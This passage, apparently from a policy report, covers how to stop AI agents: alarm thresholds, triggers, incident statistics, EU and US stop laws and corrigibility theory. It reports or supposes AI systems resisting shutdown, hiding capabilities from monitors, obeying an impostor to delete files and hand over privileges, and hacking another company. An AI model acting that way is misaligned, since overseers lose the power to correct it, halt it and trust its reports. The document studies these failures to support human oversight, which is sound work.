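Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, about 5%, are genuine. The alarm misses almost no unsafe days, but safe days are so much more common that false alarms on a small share of them outnumber the genuine alarms.

Since 5% is above the 2% threshold, the clerk should stop the agent at every alarm, although about nineteen stops in twenty will be needless. In a year of 250 working days, the company would make about five needless stops, costing £100,000 in total. It would also avert a £1,000,000 loss about once every four years, which is worth about £250,000 a year. If the alarm went off on more than about 5% of safe days, an alarm alone would no longer justify a stop, and the clerk would need some other sign of trouble.

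The rule is hard to follow in practice. A clerk who obeys it will stop the agent about twenty times before a stop turns out to be necessary. Everyone in the office notices the overtime after each false alarm, while the company may wait four years to see the benefit. Many clerks would start to delay stopping the agent until they felt more certain.

Pilots show how strong this reluctance can be. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing and try again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that found pilots did so in only about 3% of cases. They have the training, the authority and a clear rule, but they have also seen unstable approaches end in normal landings, which probably makes the rule seem too cautious.

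The company can make clerks less reluctant to order a stop by telling them in advance that it expects about twenty false alarms for each genuine one, and by judging each stop on what the clerk knew at the time. It shouldn't punish honest mistakes. London's railway byelaws sensibly fine people for activating an emergency system only if they do so "without reasonable cause".

Publicizing stop buttons may help too. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to the ones on its escalators because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. Boston's authority ran a campaign about its buttons after the death at Davis station. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. That is encouraging, though one rescue doesn't prove the campaign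 worked.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. If the company would bear only £100,000 of the £1,000,000 loss and other people the rest, its own threshold would be about 17%. It would ignore an alarm that is right 5% of the time, even though stopping the system would be better for the public. An official who bears none of the cost of stopping would tend to stop the system too readily. These biases are a good reason to give someone besides the operator the power to order a stop, and to make that person account for the disruption.

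### Triggers fixed in advance

A company can avoid some hesitation by deciding beforehand what will trigger a stop. It might suspend the invoice agent automatically whenever a new recipient receives more than £10,000 in a day. The trigger works at any hour and spares the clerk an awkward judgement, but it only covers problems that somebody has anticipated.

AI agents are likely to do things that nobody anticipated. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that this assumption becomes unreliable when the system can plan and adapt. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in an office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person,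 wearing a blazer and tie. When someone told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and controls, and the results in its own offices improved. But at the Wall Street Journal, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A limit on losses would have caught some of this, but probably nobody would have written a rule in advance against ordering live fish.

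Triggers can also miss harm that builds up through individually reasonable steps. Perez cites *SafetyDrift*, a study whose monitor looked at sequences of actions instead of single ones. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. This is promising, although a monitor trained on known violations may do worse with new kinds.

Fixed triggers therefore work best as a minimum. Someone should have to stop the agent when a trigger is met, but anyone allowed to stop it should be free to do so sooner. The company could also pause the agent whenever it does something for the first time, such as using a new tool or placing an order when it has previously only made payments. This would produce many false alarms, but each pause would do little harm.

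### Capacity, authority, evidence and standing

Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that a switch is only one part of a working stop. The other parts concern who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The table compares an escalator with an AI agent on each of Perez's four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can a person halt, and where? | One button halts the whole machine | Each control halts only part of the system |
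| Interruption authority | Who may order the stop? | Anyone present | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator may each stop a part; nobody has authority over the whole |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough? | A hazard that everyone can see | Mostly the operating company's own judgement, on evidence that the system may have corrupted |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Developer, deployer and user each know something, with no procedure for combining it |

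The framework is useful because a stop can fail on one dimension even when it meets the others. For example, when the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic had the technical means to cut off access, and the dispute was about the other dimensions.

More people may be entitled to recommend a stop than to order one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. If an employee smells gas, the refinery must take the report seriously even if that employee doesn't know how to shut the unit down safely.

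The invoice company could copy this. A firm that calls to say it hasn't been paid has important information but no authority over the agent, so any clerk who takes such a call should be able to pause the agent at once. Shutting it down for a week is a bigger decision, which the company might reserve for its finance director and a named deputy.

### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database suggests how often each part is missing. The database snapshot contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 while developing the questions and removed another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, Perez recorded what, if anything, had interrupted the system.

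| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or the executive ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

The kill switch that people imagine was the rarest kind of stop. Most stops were decisions by institutions, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release in 2016. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes, which is roughly consistent with the threshold rule when H is hundreds of lives.

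Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classified 340 as cases in which someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its problems were well documented, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else halted it.

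Authority was the missing element in 87% of such cases involving systems that do not act by themselves, but in only 14% of those involving agents, the systems most like the invoice company's. The lower figure makes sense for that company, which does not need a new law to switch off its own software.

The results on what stopped the system deserve more confidence than those on whether a stop was feasible. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents separately. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez settled disagreements by rules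 fixed in advance, then checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them, which suggests that both models sometimes made the same mistake.

The finding that authority is usually missing is weaker still. Perez's convention was to code harm from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the difficulty of screening such content would code many of those cases differently. The finding about agents rests on 35 incidents. Of the 30 in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents.

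The 80% figure is more reliable as a description of the database than as an estimate of how often people fail to stop misbehaving systems. The database probably underrepresents successful stops, because a clerk who halts an agent before it does any damage rarely makes the news.

### What European law requires

Few laws give anyone clear authority to stop an AI system. Of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed, only the EU's AI Act, one of Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's AI law contain binding provisions for halting a system in operation. The other binding provisions concern a service or its use. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most fully, since developers and providers must respond to a serious incident and state agencies may require a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, so several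 agencies could each wait for another to act. The survey somewhat understates what the law as a whole can do because it excludes rules, such as vehicle codes, for older activities that now use AI.

The EU's AI Act spreads its main duties for high-risk systems over three articles.

- **Article 14** concerns design. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must enable the people overseeing it to interrupt it. They must also be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the text published by the European Commission, these abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate".
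- **Article 20** concerns systems already on the market. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the companies that distribute and use it.
- **Article 26(5)** concerns the deployer, which must monitor the system in accordance with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market.

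None of these duties applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that amendments in 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays a company's own bills probably isn't high-risk, so the Act may never require its owner to be able to stop it.

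When the duties do apply, the deployer itself will have to judge whether the conditions for a suspension exist, using the provider's instructions. Perez observes that no public authority may use the stop button required by Article 14. Authorities can restrict or withdraw a system through their market powers, but these work more slowly. When a system breaks the rules, the authority may give its operator up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it.

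A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must cooperate and give the firm reasonable technical access, mainly so that the firm can show that the system complies. The firm may therefore be less able to stop the system than the company that still runs it.

Perez proposes modest repairs. Deployers would see the provider's test records and report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of informing the provider first. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. These repairs would help most with the problem of incentives, because the authority would no longer depend on a company that loses money when its system stops.

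### The US AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, no AI law gives an official the power to halt a running system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) would create that power over systems from the largest developers. It covers a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The invoice company would therefore have no duties under the bill, although the supplier of its model might.

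Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have fifteen days to report a "covered incident", which can take any of four forms outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
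- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance. The company could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would take in more each day than the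 larger fine, so the government might also need to use its power to seek a court order.

One objection is that the bill gives too much authority to a single official. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred and would also hear the company's first appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could go to a federal appeals court during or after this process. The definition of loss of control is also broad enough to cover trivial cases, since software often pursues unintended goals in minor ways.

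Supporters can reply that the bill doesn't let the government shut down a system itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order and that officials would get no direct access to its servers. An order might only slow the system or disable one capability, and the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress. These limits matter, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a company could lose weeks of business before judges considered whether the order was justified. A faster court hearing would reduce that loss.

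Another objection is that a shutdown would disrupt everyone who depends on the model. The bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup or an earlier version, but only when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The clause on emergency orders only requires action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. In the terms of the threshold rule, the clause covers H but not C. Congress could fix this by requiring every order to include an estimate of the disruption.

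The bill might also miss the kind of event that inspired it. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu argued in August that unauthorised hacking by AI models made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

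A lawyer could argue that agents that had broken into another company were no longer part of a test. The requirement that a company offer its system to others would be harder to overcome. If Congress wants to cover such attacks, it should extend the bill to unreleased models and state that the testing exemption ends when a system leaves its test environment.

Perez also criticizes the emergency power for coming too late, since it requires a completed incident. This is right about deaths and economic damage but less persuasive about sabotage and concealment, which may be early warnings from a system that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A government arguably should need more evidence to stop a system than a company needs to stop its own software, but it could still order a short pause on credible evidence of imminent harm.

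On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better next year. House Democrats have elected Lieu caucus chair, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party won majorities in both chambers. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues find it unclear what the party's AI legislation will look like.

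California has tried twice to require a stop, but neither bill was enacted. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a requirement missing from the emergency clause of the federal bill. The PAUSE Act covered companion chatbots. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

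The state's existing laws are narrower. Developers must report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but that law does not let the office order a stop. Another law does require a stop, but only for a single customer and only over labelling. The provider of a generative AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output.

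### Stop orders from impostors

Allowing more people to order a stop gives an impostor more people to impersonate. *Agents of Chaos*, a study that Natalie Shapira and colleagues published in February 2026, describes an agent that obeyed a stranger using its owner's display name. According to Perez, the agent identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation, and checked nothing else.

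The stranger got the agent to shut down, but also to delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges. If the agent had only shut down, the real owner could have restarted it after a short interruption. Deleting the files may have destroyed work and evidence, and transferring the privileges gave the stranger control. A stop order should therefore never authorize deleting anything or changing who is in charge.

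Checking identity takes time, which matters when the agent is losing £1,000 a minute. The company can ask for more proof when a false order would do more damage. Pausing the invoice agent on a false order costs about £50, so any clerk with an ordinary staff login should be able to pause it. Shutting it down for several days should require confirmation from someone the company can call back on a known number. If a caller claims to be from the bank and demands an immediate halt, the clerk can pause the agent first and verify the caller afterwards.

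A fraudster might want the agent to stop, because hurried staff will then be paying bills by hand and may be easier to deceive with false bank details. During a stop, the accounts staff should keep the company's usual checks on new recipients, however long the queue becomes.

Attackers can also target the stop mechanism. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez concludes that the systems that check and carry out a stop order should work independently of the agent, which should have no part in deciding whether a valid order applies to it.

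### Conditions for restarting

Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a false order to restart would put a faulty agent back to work and could do more harm than a false order to stop. The AI instruments in Perez's survey don't settle who may authorise a restart, so a company has to set its own conditions: someone has found the cause, someone has tested the remedy, and a person other than the operator agrees.

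Finding the cause is harder than repairing the damage. OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face after it had repaired its compromised service, but before it understood its agents' behaviour. If the invoice agent paid a fraudster, blocking the fraudster's account doesn't explain why the agent accepted the new bank details, and the agent will probably accept the next fraudulent details too.

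Testing cannot replace this work. Suppose the repaired agent, without permission to pay, processes old invoices one recorded working day at a time. If it gets through n days without a fault, a standard statistical rule puts its true fault rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The company would need 150 faultless days to show that the rate is below the 2% threshold, and 3,000, or twelve years of records, to show that the agent is back to one bad day in 1,000. The rule also assumes that future invoices will resemble the old ones, and invoices from a new kind of fraud would not.

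The tests should therefore include the case that caused the stop and variations on it. For the fraudulent email, staff might change the sender, the wording and the amount, and see whether the agent still refuses to pay. If the agent refuses only the original email, the repair is too narrow.

Sometimes nobody can find the cause. The company might still restart the agent if it can reduce the harm a recurrence would do, for example by letting it pay only accounts the company has paid before. This lowers H while keeping most of the benefit, since most bills come from familiar firms. The agent can return to full operation if someone finds the cause.

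The operator shouldn't approve the restart alone, because the operator is under daily pressure to end the stop. Unpaid bills are piling up, the staff are tired, and whoever made the repair naturally believes it works. At the invoice company, the internal auditor could read the explanation and the test results and ask what would have happened if the repair had failed. The auditor doesn't need to be an engineer, but must be able to refuse the restart without being punished for it.

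Stops ordered by a government need an additional safeguard. Perez recommends that each order state its reasons, the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. The order should also expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Expiry would be dangerous for a company's own stop, since a faulty agent could restart simply because nobody had dealt with it. It makes more sense for a government order, because the officials don't share the burdens it places on the company and its customers. If the cause is still unknown when the period ends, officials have a strong argument for renewing the order, but they should have to make it openly.

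## Whether an AI system would accept being stopped

The company can cut the invoice agent off at the bank whether or not the agent cooperates, so the company has had little reason to ask how the agent would respond to being stopped. A more capable system might find another credential, persuade a clerk not to stop it, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone acts. People in charge of such a system would want some assurance that it would accept being stopped, as well as controls that work if it doesn't.

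Researchers have studied this question mainly with mathematical models. In these models, a system "prefers" an outcome if its design leads it to choose that outcome when it can, whether or not it has feelings.

### Why a goal can become a reason to avoid shutdown

The usual argument is that an AI system could have a reason to resist being stopped even without a survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch helps it succeed. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

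Suppose the invoice agent's only goal is to pay as many invoices as possible. If it were shut down halfway through an eight-hour day, it would pay 480 fewer invoices, so anything that made the shutdown less likely would improve its expected score.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals. If the agent also gives weight to what the company wants, disobeying an order would work against one of its own goals, and the general argument doesn't establish which goal would outweigh the other. This is a good objection, but it only shows that resistance isn't inevitable, and nobody can simply look up how much weight a trained model gives to each of its goals.

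In contrived tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, at rates that varied greatly with the model and the setting. Thorstad points out that the most comprehensive study used a single task in which no serious harm was at stake, and that the problem persisted largely in one of its thirteen models. When researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer, the behaviour disappeared in the three models they tested, so some of the apparent resistance may have come from the models' confusion about what they were supposed to do. This is only partly reassuring, because orders given in a real emergency may also be unclear.

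### What corrigibility asks for

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" for a system's acceptance of outside correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their definition, which makes four demands of a system:

- It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
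- It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault.
- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

These demands require much more than obeying an order to stop. The invoice agent would fail the second if it hid a run of duplicate payments so that nobody thought of stopping it, and the last if it halted on command but left a helper agent paying bills.

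Soares and colleagues also wrote a formal version for a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should make any new systems it builds corrigible too, and otherwise pursue its normal task. Without the ban on causing a press, a system that scored higher by shutting down than by working might press its own button or frighten the staff into pressing it. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered did not meet the requirement that new systems be corrigible, and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

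Utility indifference, one of the first proposed solutions, gives the system as many points for shutting down as it expects to earn by continuing. An agent that expects 480 more points from an afternoon's work receives 480 points when it shuts down, so it has nothing to gain by resisting.

The amount of compensation has to be right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which the compensation equals the reward the system would expect from continuing past the point where someone might press the button. Suppose a manager reviews the system's work at noon and may then shut the system down. The review takes time, so the afternoon is worth 400 points with a review and 480 without one. Compensation of 400 points makes the system indifferent to the button during the review, but it can still gain 80 points by avoiding the review.

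Even correct compensation gives the system no reason to help with shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent system need not maintain equipment used only for shutdown, make sure it receives the right instruction, or avoid creating other systems that resist correction.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a system would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

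Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Waiting is the best choice because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The advantage of waiting depends on the human's decision carrying information about the action. If the human tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

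Real people make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision, whether by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. The value of waiting becomes

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

The robot waits as long as this is more than 1, which is true when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so it will defer even to a human who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

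The result changes if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot therefore defers only if e is below about 0.02, so it would bypass a human who made one mistake in twenty-five decisions.

More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. When acting looks better than switching off, the robot defers while

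e < (1 − p) × L / (p × G + (1 − p) × L)

The robot's willingness to defer depends on how uncertain it is that its action is good and how reliably the human judges that action. As the robot approaches certainty that the action is good, the human error rate it will tolerate falls towards zero.

This is most worrying when the robot's confidence is mistaken, because it then bypasses the human when it most needs correction. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, the true probability is still 70%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts at once, which has a true expected value of 1, although waiting would have had an expected value of 6.35.

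The fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the original model the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, the human might wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 4.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

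Sometimes a system shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But in the off-switch game, the system judges how reliable the human is. An invoice agent that overestimated its grasp of accounting could judge an experienced clerk to be as unreliable as the toddler.

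### What the game takes for granted

The most serious objection is that the robot already aims to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem and proposes a way to alter any goal so that the system accepts changes to it. If the invoice agent's only goal is to pay as many invoices as possible, a manager's decision to stop it is no evidence that stopping would increase the number paid.

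The philosopher Sven Neth disputes the game's guarantee in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), which Thorstad cites as a challenge to this approach. One weak point is the game's assumption about learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. A system that doesn't treat the human's decision as information doesn't get this benefit from waiting for it.

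A system might not update its beliefs in the way the model assumes, or might decide not to update them at all when people express their preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answer several criticisms of the framework but concede that this one remains open. Carey and Everitt warn that a system with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore instructions that would correct an important error.

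The robot must also be able to get the information without losing any payoff. If asking the human reduces the payoff by more than 6 in the first example, perhaps because of the delay, the robot will act at once even though the human makes no mistakes.

The way developers collect human preferences may also make people look less reliable than they are. They often show a person two answers from a language model and require a choice. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a rational person may be unable to rank the answers, because one is more helpful and the other more cautious, and may choose differently when asked again. A system that treats this as error will overestimate e and defer less. Letting people say they can't rank the answers would remove this source of apparent error, but not their real mistakes.

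### When the system knows more than the human

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the system may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete unwanted files from a person's computer. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

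| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission. On version 1.0, the person faces an equal chance of +3 and −5, so the best answer is no. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so the best answer is yes. The expected value over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

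The pair do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The person then knows that any request is about the new code, and can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. Although the assistant now bypasses the person half the time, their expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make the right decision in all four cases, and the expected value would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a system loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. They also find that giving the human only some of the missing information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the system defer less. So the company can't assume that adding one more figure to the clerk's screen will make a system wait more often.

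The proof assumes that human feedback is free and that the human and the system interact only once. The result is still troubling because the system can bypass the human without any bad motive. An observer would have trouble telling whether it was using its private knowledge to help or to do harm. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief undermine both their guarantees and those of the original game, and they leave the problem to future work.

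### A definition that includes the human

Carey and Everitt define control by what the system and the person do together. They imagine a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might persuade someone not to leave, or open a new window after the person has closed the old one. To rule out both, they require three things of a system, which together they call shutdown instructability:

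- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information available to the human, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than a chosen neutral level.

The last condition prevents a system from protecting itself by becoming indispensable. For example, if the invoice agent kept the only record of which bills it had paid, stopping it could be too disruptive even if it obeyed perfectly.

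Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient system complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the system always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down would do no harm on average.

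The definition still permits some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human could reasonably let it continue because the benefit was so large. The definition also requires constant supervision. For a company, it is mainly useful as a reminder that an obedient agent's safety is limited by what the clerk overseeing it knows and by how safe the fallback is.

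### Learners that disregard interruptions

Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on AI systems' resistance to being stopped but haven't found a robust solution. One line of work tries to prevent a system from learning to resist.

Suppose a learning agent earns 10 points for a batch of foreign invoices and 6 for a batch of domestic ones. A supervisor interrupts half the foreign batches, which then earn nothing. An agent that averages its actual scores will value a foreign batch at 5, so it will learn to prefer domestic batches and thereby avoid interruption, even though nobody intended this.

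In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong developed versions of popular learning algorithms that don't learn to prevent interruptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related property of Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates an action's value as if the system will always act optimally afterwards. A Q-learning system would still value a foreign batch at 10, as long as its program treated the interruption as a forced change in later behaviour and not as a bad result of choosing that batch.

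This approach assumes that a system would learn to resist interruptions by experiencing them. That may be true of a simple learner, but a system that can reason about its off switch might see the advantage of disabling the switch before anyone has used it. Carey and Everitt classify the approach as a form of utility indifference, so it also gives the system no reason to repair a broken switch or keep its helpers under control.

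### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to show why it is hard to make an ordinary goal-directed system both useful and willing to shut down. As Thorstad explains, Thornley considers a system that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it.

Suppose that continuing to work is worth 10 to the system, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the system does nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 7. Reducing the chance of a press to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4, while increasing it to 90% lowers the expected value to 4.6. The system therefore tries to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down were worth 10 and working were worth 4, it would try to get someone to press it.

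Thornley's first theorem establishes this under six assumptions:

1. The system's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. Shifting probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices.
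6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows.

Benavoli and colleagues also restate the result that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses the shutdown button.

Thorstad disputes the last assumption with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would prefer to eat it, but once its owner says "drop it", the dog prefers to obey. A system that cares about human wishes could likewise prefer to keep working, then prefer to stop once someone asks it to. An urgent request would also give it evidence that continuing might be disastrous.

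The objection works if the system already cares enough about human wishes, and whether it does is a large part of what people want to find out. The objection is also weaker for a system that acts early. In Thorstad's model, the human can make the request before the system can interfere with the button, but a system that expected a risk of shutdown next month might disable the button today. Thornley has pointed out that a system could be willing to give something up now in order to manipulate the button later.

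Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) give a different argument for expecting a system to resist shutdown. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best performance in training. If one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the system can keep returning to produces another goal. This second goal favours staying on if the system values the future enough. With nine such states, at most about one in ten of the possible goals would favour shutdown.

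Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal a kind it has never encountered. This is a persuasive argument against treating all the goals as equally likely, but it doesn't establish which general lesson a particular model has learned about shutdown.

Thornley's own solution is to give a system incomplete preferences. In standard theory, a decision-maker faced with two outcomes either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's system would have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. The invoice agent would rather pay 400 invoices than 300 before a noon shutdown, but would have no preference between any morning's work and any full day's.

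An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between a morning with 400 paid invoices and a full day with either 800 or 900, while still preferring 900 to 800. If the agent were instead indifferent between the morning and each full day, consistency would make it indifferent between 800 and 900 too, and it would have no reason to do the better day's work.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, small simulated mazes where an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up with each possible game length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a game of a given length, averaged over the lengths it actually produces. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on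 both.

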